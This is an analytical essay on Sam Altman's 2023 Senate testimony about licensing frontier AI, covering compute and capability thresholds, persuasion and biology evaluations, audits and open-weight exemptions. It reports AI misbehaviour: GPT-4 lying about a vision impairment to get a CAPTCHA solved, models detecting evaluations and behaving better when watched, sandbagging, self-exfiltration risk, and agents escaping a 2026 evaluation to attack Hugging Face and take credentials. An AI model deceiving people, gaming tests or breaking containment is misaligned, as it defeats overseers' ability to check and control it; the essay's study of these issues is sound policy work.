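Sara Hooker, then head of research lab Cohere For AI, part of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute lines in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds were likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the formula, Llama 3 8B also used roughly a fifth as much compute, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP compared with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Hooker's comparison of sizes does not show this by itself, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it learns from enough text.

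Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, conceded much of this. They called training compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each of these links is loose. They argued that Hooker had misunderstood what the threshold was for. In their scheme, compute is only a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining. Capability tests and risk assessments then determine what precautions the developer must take. For the filter, they wanted a measure that is cheap, hard to manipulate and available before training starts, and they thought only compute qualified.

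Their defence works better for registration than for licensing. Heim and Koessler held that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. The developer of a harmless model that crosses a registration line only has to file an unnecessary report, but under licensing it would have to wait for permission and might not get it. Altman told Ossoff that systems above the line should "be licensed in a very intense way", which is a heavy requirement to base on a rough estimate. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, an agency could use compute to decide who must apply for a licence, but it should not refuse one merely because a model is large.

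Their answer is weaker for models that fall below the compute threshold. Writing in May 2024, they expected that improvements made after the main training run would not let a model overtake others trained with many times more compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Four months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon followed. This weakened the assumption that a model below the threshold is unlikely to be dangerous, although training compute still matters because reasoning models start from a large training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported using compute to regulate AI, but also predicted that progress in hardware and software would make such rules less effective over time.

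The two sides recommend similar remedies but differ more on what to conclude from the same weaknesses. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the field and measures that combine compute with other signs of risk. Heim and Koessler also wanted regular updates and additional measures. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against using a fixed compute threshold alone to decide which models are dangerous, but a weaker one against a threshold that regulators revise often and use only to decide which models to examine first.

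### OpenAI's own list of capabilities

In December 2023, seven months after the hearing, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the closest thing to the list that Ossoff had asked for. It set internal rules for testing OpenAI's models and deciding whether to develop or release them. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would score each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. It would deploy a model only if its scores were Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and continue developing it only if they were High or below.

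The list therefore included both of Altman's improvised examples, now divided into levels. A model rated Medium for persuasion could write content about as convincing as typical human writing, while one rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. A model rated High for biology could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or give people with basic training meaningful help in making a weapon. These descriptions are far more useful to a regulator than "X, Y, and Z", but OpenAI wrote the scale, scored its own models and could change the rules whenever it liked.

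OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels, and it tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Altman had first proposed persuasion as a reason to license a model, but it no longer affected whether OpenAI could release one under the framework. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company may reasonably want that freedom, but a regulator could hardly grant it, because one careless developer would then lower the standard for everyone.

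### Which models can persuade?

Taken literally, Altman's persuasion threshold would already have covered GPT-4. Minutes after he proposed it, he told Ossoff that "these systems do have the capability to influence", in both obvious and subtle ways. But he had told Hirono that he wanted licensing mainly for systems closer to AGI, so he must have meant an unusual ability to persuade. The obvious standard is whether a model is more persuasive than skilled humans.

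Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested that in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the studies of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

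| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI was still more persuasive. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked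 to the various groups of humans.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This complicates a capability threshold, because a developer could bring its model down to the level of human experts by capping the length and speed of its replies, without changing the model's weights. A licensing agency would have to decide whether it was judging the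 model or the product. For an open-weight model, only the unrestricted result would be relevant, since users can remove a cap.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent about a quarter of an hour in a written conversation with a stranger, and voters and consumers may be less patient. The experiments are strong evidence that leading models can out-argue experts in text, so Altman's line would cover the tested models if it meant beating human experts in a single text conversation.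 But his definition also included "manipulate", and if that meant control over what people believe months later, the evidence is far too weak to show that the models can do it.

A compute threshold would be a poor way to identify persuasive models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training a model to persuade, along with giving it suitable instructions, could matter more than its size. After such training, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Meta had trained the Llama model with roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order.

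### Which models can help create biological agents?

The scope of Altman's biological example depends on the words "help" and "novel", though the example sounds more precise. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology under its framework. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under the revised framework, High covers models that could help novices make known threats. Critical covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Altman's phrase about novel agents is therefore closer to Critical, though people without expertise making known pathogens may be the more immediate danger.

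Anthropic, a rival American developer, drew a similar distinction in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If "help" in Altman's line means any significant assistance to capable people, Mythos 5 probably comes close to crossing it. If the line requires the model to make a new weapon possible, Mythos 5 falls short by Anthropic's own judgement, which a licensing agency would need some way to check.

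Read literally, the phrase would also cover models that Altman probably did not have in mind. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses were novel biological agents, but they do not infect humans. Doctors may one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A usable threshold would have to specify danger to people, animals or crops as well as novelty.

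To cover specialised models, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many laboratories, and data quality often matters more than the amount of compute. For biology, a capability threshold would therefore be much better targeted than a compute threshold, if someone could define it precisely and test for it safely.

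### A threshold before training starts

Even a precisely worded capability line could not by itself trigger a development licence, because there is no model to test before training. Forecasts, on which Altman's June wording relied, could partly fill this gap. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. But it also wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, performance had declined as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Average scores on short programming problems are also easier to forecast than whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which may depend on a few missing pieces of knowledge. Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of dangerous capabilities too unreliable to base a threshold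 on, noting that forecasters disagreed widely.

Another possibility is to test models during training. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled. A model that started well below a capability line could then trigger a licence requirement partway through training. The developer would have to stop training until the agency decided, perhaps leaving thousands of expensive chips idle. That would give companies a strong reason to apply early, but also a reason to make their tests as undemanding as possible.

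A workable law would probably have used both of Altman's lines. Developers planning to exceed a compute threshold would have had to apply for a licence before training, and capability tests would have determined whether they could finish and release the model. The release rule would have had to apply below the compute threshold too, or distilled and specialised models would have escaped it. But a small developer that never tests its model for dangerous capabilities can't know that it needs a licence. Congress would therefore have had to require some testing from developers below the licensing threshold, and the simplest way to specify which developers would have been a second, lower compute threshold.

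## Safety tests and independent audits

The second rule Altman proposed to Kennedy was a set of safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer deployed it. The third rule was to require independent audits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, the auditors would say whether a model met "stated safety thresholds" and required scores on particular questions.

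His one example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-exfiltrates if it copies its own weights out of the developer's computers without permission, and it self-replicates if it sets up working copies of itself elsewhere. A model that could do both would undermine the rest of the licensing scheme, because an agency can withdraw a licence only from a developer that still controls the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, similarly warned that limiting what a system can do may become much harder once it can copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new obstacles.

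Altman asked for less in his written testimony. He wanted safety requirements to include internal and external testing before release, with the results published, but he did not say there that a model had to pass the tests. A developer could have met this request by publishing alarming test results and releasing the model anyway.

Publishing test results would still have some value. Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories issue scorecards like the nutrition labels on food. Altman thought it was a great idea and wanted both companies and outside bodies to publish each model's strengths and weaknesses. As a precedent, Blumenthal cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests competing face recognition products and publishes their accuracy. Scorecards help customers who want an accurate chatbot, but they do little for people harmed by someone else's use of a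 model, because those people didn't choose it. For the dangers Kennedy had in mind, requiring models to pass a test matters more than publishing their scores.

### The list that Altman promised Kennedy

Altman told Kennedy that OpenAI could send "a long other list" of important evaluations, and Kennedy asked for it. Kennedy then asked in writing which dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and which specific tests a model had to pass before deployment.

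In reply to the first, Altman enclosed a document that OpenAI had published in March, which takes up about sixty pages of the printed Senate record. He referred Kennedy to a list on its fourth page. There, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* names twelve areas of risk that the company had explored:

- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact
- harmful content
- bias and unequal quality of service for different groups
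- disinformation and influence operations
- the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, which include self-replication
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration, meaning a faster race between AI developers
- overreliance by users

Most of these are subjects of study rather than tests. Only weapons, cybersecurity and emergent behaviours clearly concern the severe dangers that Altman and Kennedy had discussed. Examining GPT-4 alone could not determine its economic impact, which depends on how employers use it.

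Altman did not list any required tests in answer to the second question either. He wrote that OpenAI tested completely new models extensively but put small changes to existing models through only some of those tests. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point at which the model and its safeguards seemed safe enough. An auditor could check a refusal rate by resending the requests and counting the refusals, but for convergence could check only whether OpenAI's staff had reached their judgement sensibly.

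Altman said in his written testimony that GPT-4 refused more than 99 per cent of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallowed. If users made a million such requests, a model that refused 99 per cent of them would still answer 10,000. A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model is unable to produce the content. Someone who steals the weights, or finds wording that gets past the refusals, can use that ability. The System Card said that OpenAI's safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases". A licensing test would therefore need to measure the model's abilities and its safeguards separately.

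OpenAI could hardly have sent Kennedy an agreed set of safety tests in June 2023, because the field did not have one. Altman wrote that standardised evaluations were still an active subject of research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. His proposal concerned future models, so the tests could have matured before the law required them. But he had described them to Kennedy as if a list were ready to send, and an agency that opened in 2023 would have had to develop its own passing thresholds before it could fail any model. OpenAI came closer to defining such thresholds that December, in its Preparedness Framework.

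### Before training or before deployment

Altman was inconsistent about when the tests should happen. He told Kennedy that a model should pass them before deployment, but when Hawley asked him about a pause, he spoke of standards that a model must pass before training.

Before training, the agency could judge only the developer's plans and precautions, as it would for a development licence. Before deployment, it could test the finished model with and without its safeguards. It would need security inspectors for the earlier check and specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity for the later one. A refusal would cost the developer much more after it had paid for training, so the agency would face more pressure to approve at the later stage.

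The remark to Hawley may have been a slip. Altman immediately added that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4's deployment, and no senator asked him to choose. But testing only before deployment is inadequate, as his own example shows. A model that can copy itself out of a company's computers could do so while employees are still testing it or using it internally. The developer would need to look for that ability during training, and at the latest before giving the finished model network access.

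Kinniment and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments. They built four simple agents, programs that let a language model take actions on a computer, and gave them twelve tasks related to self-replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this result gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran evaluations partway through training.

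### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent over six months on evaluations, outside red teaming and dangerous-capability testing. In his written testimony, he described the same period as one of "evaluating, testing, and improving", so testing did not take up all of it.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. The experts tried to make early versions of the model misbehave, then tried again after OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI also built automated tests that sent the model requests for hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with illegal acts, then used software and human reviewers to classify its answers. These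 tests let OpenAI compare successive versions quickly.

Without safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models. To make the model safer, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in its training data, trained it to refuse certain requests and set up systems to detect misuse. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was not vastly better at cybersecurity than its predecessors, though it could make some steps of an attack cheaper.

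OpenAI called the red teaming useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It had chosen experts for their research or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this probably biased the testing towards risks that already worried academics and AI firms. The System Card dates OpenAI's internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, four days before release, although the company had tested several similar versions earlier.

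Some members of the public used GPT-4 before the testing ended. On the day of the release, Microsoft revealed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine had been running on an early version for five weeks. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Marcus told the senators that Microsoft should have withdrawn it temporarily, and that he was pushed into policy work because the company didn't. Altman's statement to Hawley that OpenAI "waited more than 6 months to deploy" GPT-4 was therefore true of OpenAI's own products but not of its main partner's. Under a licensing law, the agency would have had to decide whether a partner's preview counted as deployment.

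### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

ARC's evaluation of GPT-4 came closest to the test that Altman described to Kennedy. ARC's evaluations team examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI treated this behaviour as a form of power-seeking, because money, computers and extra copies of itself could help a system pursue almost any goal. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded ARC, and the evaluations team became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023.

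OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, but ARC could not fine-tune them and did not receive the final version. In the experiments, a program let GPT-4 plan and take actions, and researchers carried out some steps for it. In one widely reported exercise, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment and got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. But ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective at the autonomous replication task", and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of it.

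ARC did not test the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released to the public. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning. Extra training on the relevant tasks might have improved performance, and the final version had gained abilities relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. The evaluation was good evidence that GPT-4 was not close to spreading by itself, but only weak evidence about how much further work would bring it close. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), which ARC published three days after the release, covered both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In it, ARC argued that developers of more capable models now needed to check carefully for this ability, because its absence was no longer obvious.

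In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, giving staff and outside groups only days to test some of its leading models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automated tests save time on repeated questions, but they are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

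### What makes an audit different from a test

A test shows what a model does under particular conditions, while an audit checks whether a developer has met its obligations. To do this, an auditor may need to examine records, interview staff and repeat the developer's tests. In his opening statement, Altman said that OpenAI already engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system. In his written testimony for the same hearing, he said only that they gave feedback. The written testimony better describes what happened with GPT-4, because the experts had no agreed standard for passing or failing it.

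The value of an audit depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, what standard applies, and what follows from failure. Altman addressed some of these matters:

| | Altman's 2023 proposals | ARC's evaluation of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Experts from outside the company and the agency; no method of choosing them | OpenAI invited ARC |
| Payment | Not specified | No rule required independent funding |
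| Access | Not specified | Several early versions; no fine-tuning and no final version |
| Standard | Stated thresholds and percentages, still to be written | None |
| Result of failure | Not specified for an audit; the agency could withdraw a licence | OpenAI would decide |

Payment matters because an auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were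 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. AI risks are harder to measure than pollution, so an AI auditor would have more room to interpret results in a company's favour. Altman's agency could have collected fees from licence holders and assigned auditors itself, but he did not suggest this.

In practice, developers still arrange their own testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the open letter that Hawley had raised, surveyed AI companies on whether they had commissioned independent organisations to look for dangerous capabilities before release. It defined independence as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Paying for a test creates a financial tie, so a strict reading would exclude most commercial testing firms. Testers who refuse payment avoid this problem but depend on donors,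 and there may be too few of them to examine every frontier model.

An auditor also needs access to the right version of the model. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version they had tested. One company said it ran evaluations on a checkpoint, a copy saved before training ended, and then confirmed the automated results on the final model. That is better than what ARC could do in 2023, but human red teamers might still have found something new in the final model.

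Marcus told the senators that testers also need to know about the training data. If that data included the test questions, a model may score well only because it has memorised the answers. Altman endorsed outside scrutiny in general terms but never promised to give auditors the training data. Without it, an auditor would have to write new questions for each audit and keep them secret.

The largest gap is what would happen after a model failed a test. Altman told Kennedy that auditors would say whether a model "is or isn't in compliance", but he did not say whether an adverse finding would block deployment automatically or merely inform the agency. He also did not discuss whether developers could retake a test. If an unsafe model has a one in ten chance of passing a test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent versions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. To prevent companies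 from retaking tests until they passed, a regulator would have to count failed attempts and require evidence that the developer had fixed the problem.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

In his June answers, Altman saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing before new laws took effect. The White House announced such commitments on 21 July 2023. OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft promised internal and external red teaming of new models before release, partly by independent experts. The areas to test included biological, chemical and radiological risks, cybersecurity, and models' ability to "self-replicate", an example Altman had given to Kennedy. The companies also agreed to publish reports on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models.

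These commitments were the first partial implementation of OpenAI's proposals, and they followed Altman's written request much more closely than his answer to Kennedy. The companies did not have to meet a common threshold, and the outside experts could not block a release. The testing commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the existing frontier. The document gave GPT-4 and several rivals as examples of that frontier, so the commitment did not cover GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

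In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories, including companies that joined after July, on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, while the average was just over half. A low score may reflect poor disclosure rather than a broken promise, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Because the system was voluntary, companies that scored badly faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

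### Models that recognise a test

Altman's plan assumed that a model would behave the same way in a test as in real use, an assumption that has since become less secure. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to judge which were which. The researchers scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human participants.

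This experiment measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, which does not prove that they act differently during tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) offers more direct evidence. The model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to being tested.

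Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had early access to the model and found that it frequently mentioned being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend, without substantial further experiments. Under Altman's scheme, an auditor in that position could not honestly have certified either compliance or failure. The law would have needed a third verdict for inconclusive audits and a rule on whether the developer could deploy the model in the meantime.

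A model that writes working attack software during an evaluation has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the evaluation. A model that fails may lack the ability or may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure is the reassuring result in Altman's self-replication test, so auditors would need more evidence before relying on it. They could fine-tune the model to draw out hidden abilities, inspect its internals, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. All of these require much more access than ARC had to GPT-4.

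### Auditors and evaluators since 2025

Researchers have begun to specify what Altman left open. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors review particular systems for a limited time and rely partly on information from the company. At the highest, their conclusions would have to hold even if the company were trying to deceive them. The paper recommended the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a separate standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Both documents cover how to conduct an audit, but a legislature or an agency would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

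METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, shows why auditors' independence needs written rules. OpenAI shared more sensitive information with METR than ARC had received about GPT-4. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams required the right to review and approve METR's report, a condition METR disclosed. A company has good reason to check that a report does not reveal trade secrets, but an auditor that needs the company's approval for its whole report cannot guarantee that the public will see an unfavourable conclusion. A better rule would let the company remove specified secrets and require the auditor to state when the company had removed any.

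California's AB 1405, which Lehane endorsed for OpenAI, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing AI audits that state law requires. The agency would publish information about enrolled auditors, and the public would have a way to report misconduct. This is registration rather than licensing, so auditors would not need approval of their technical skill. A public register would make it easier to identify auditors with a history of complaints, but it would not require developers to commission audits or determine what auditors could see.

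In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The published investigations left outsiders with questions. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that two reports described the agents' instructions and scoring incentives but released neither. He also asked how OpenAI could tell it had identified every unauthorised action, and what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took. METR, which had investigated the incident, listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

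Three years after asking Altman about scorecards, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that events had shown the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing". He accused the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while". If the employee was right, an audit of only the finished models would have missed some of the most important evidence, which was in the company's internal records.

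Blumenthal's preferred remedy was his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he had introduced with Hawley in September 2025. The bill would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers of the most advanced systems to deploy them without taking part. Unlike the voluntary commitments, it would make testing compulsory and put a government department in charge. It would not require systems to pass the tests, so Congress would need to add that requirement to match the rule Altman had described to Kennedy.

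The companies moved voluntarily towards giving outside evaluators closer access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see how staff use it before release and examine incidents while the records are fresh. This would fill the gap between Altman's two answers about timing, because an independent evaluator would be present both before training and before deployment.

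Embedded evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Graham's model for an AI agency, faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at American power plants. It employs them itself and limits how long they may stay at one site. Embedded evaluators will be better informed than ARC was in 2023, but they will be no freer to stop a release if the AI company chooses them, pays them and can end their access.

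## What would have been exempt: smaller developers, open-source models and existing products

Licences, tests and audits would have applied only to models above the threshold. OpenAI described what it wanted for models below the threshold in two answers at the hearing and in the 22 May post, and the three descriptions differ.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman told Ossoff that a new law must not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open-source models, researchers". He thought they might still need some rules, but less capable models could proceed "with a different framework". He was firmer with Welch, saying that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, but adding of smaller developers, "We still need them to comply with things." In the post, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free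 to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

Altman wanted some rules for smaller models because people can also cause great harm with them. Marcus had already given the senators the example of an open-source language model that seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. That model was not a frontier system, and the kind of licensing scheme Altman described would not have covered it.

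Altman never said what the different framework would contain, but he supported several rules without tying them to a threshold, and these may have been candidates. He thought people should know when they are talking to an AI system, AI-generated images should be labeled, and users should be able to delete their data and keep companies from training on it. A start-up could meet most of these requirements cheaply. It is less clear whether audits would have applied to smaller developers. Altman told Blumenthal that independent audits of published test results were "very important" and mentioned no threshold, but six days later OpenAI listed audits among the burdens that should not apply to smaller models.

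OpenAI also gave two different reasons for the exemption. Altman warned Welch against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". In the post, OpenAI worried that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down" the attention paid to superintelligence. The first reason concerns cost and the second danger, so they lead to different rules for a weak model from a rich company. Google could easily afford an audit of every chatbot it makes, but the audits would achieve little if the chatbots posed no unusual danger.

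### A rule about models

OpenAI's written exemption depended on how dangerous a model was. Pirate Wires (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that Altman wanted licensing for larger companies like Google and OpenAI but not for "smaller, open-source ones". His answer to Welch can be read that way, but both of the thresholds he offered Ossoff, compute and capability, apply to a model regardless of who makes it. Google could have released a weak model without a licence, while a start-up with ten employees, a university or an open-source project would have needed one for a model above the threshold. In 2023 the difference hardly mattered, because only a few rich companies could train a frontier model.

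Legislators can instead base the threshold on a company's finances. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described a 2026 bill whose full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and spending on AI. Both figures are in a company's accounts, whereas a company has to test a model to learn what it can do. But a law of that kind would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and Altman's version would.

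Quartz noted soon after the post appeared that it was unclear which models the exemption covered. OpenAI described the threshold only as "significant". In the post, it asked for lighter treatment of technology "far below" superintelligence, whereas Altman proposed in his testimony to require licences as models approached AGI. A model much more capable than GPT-4 but nowhere near superintelligence would therefore have needed a licence under Altman's proposal but might have been exempt under the post.

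Many small companies do not train models but build products on someone else's. Marcus told Hirono that he was frightened by one such product, Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity risks before release. Altman's scheme would not have required Auto-GPT's makers to get a licence, because they had not trained a model, but small companies like theirs would have had to obey the terms of the licence holder whose model they used. Altman preferred to control such products through the API. He told Booker that start-ups building on OpenAI's models were spreading the benefits of AI widely, and that the API "does let us put safeguards in place".

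### An open-weight model above the line

The exemption depended on capability, so publishing a model's weights would not have excused its developer from licensing. A developer who wanted to publish a model above the capability threshold would have had to apply for a licence, but could not have kept many of the promises it required.

An open-source developer would first run into trouble with the development licence, because the agency would ask how it planned to protect the weights from theft, and it would plan to protect them only until it released them to the public. The agency would then have to test the finished model. Only test results without the safeguards would count, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. The agency would also need to fine-tune the model to find out what other people could train it to do.

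Suppose the model passes and the developer publishes it. From then on, most of the powers that OpenAI wanted a regulator to have would be useless:

| Power or duty | Closed model, reached through an API | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and testing the model | Needs the developer's cooperation | Anyone can do it |
| Securing the weights | Possible | Impossible |
| Restricting deployment | The developer can limit customers and uses | Only through licence terms that users can ignore |
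| Watching for misuse | The developer can see requests | Nobody sees what private copies do |
| Correcting a fault | One change reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches off access | Existing copies keep working |

Monitoring for misuse was one of the safeguards Altman relied on most. When Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, asked about false election information, he said OpenAI might allow someone to generate one misleading tweet but could detect a person generating a lot of them. A developer can't do this for a model that people run on their own computers.

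An agency could not reverse a mistaken approval of an open-weight model once the weights were published, as it could with a closed model. It would therefore have good reason to demand a wider margin of safety for open-weight models, and a cautious agency might never approve one. The licensing rule would then amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, though OpenAI did not call it that. Altman praised the open-source community several times at the hearing, and no senator asked him what would happen when its models reached the licensing threshold.

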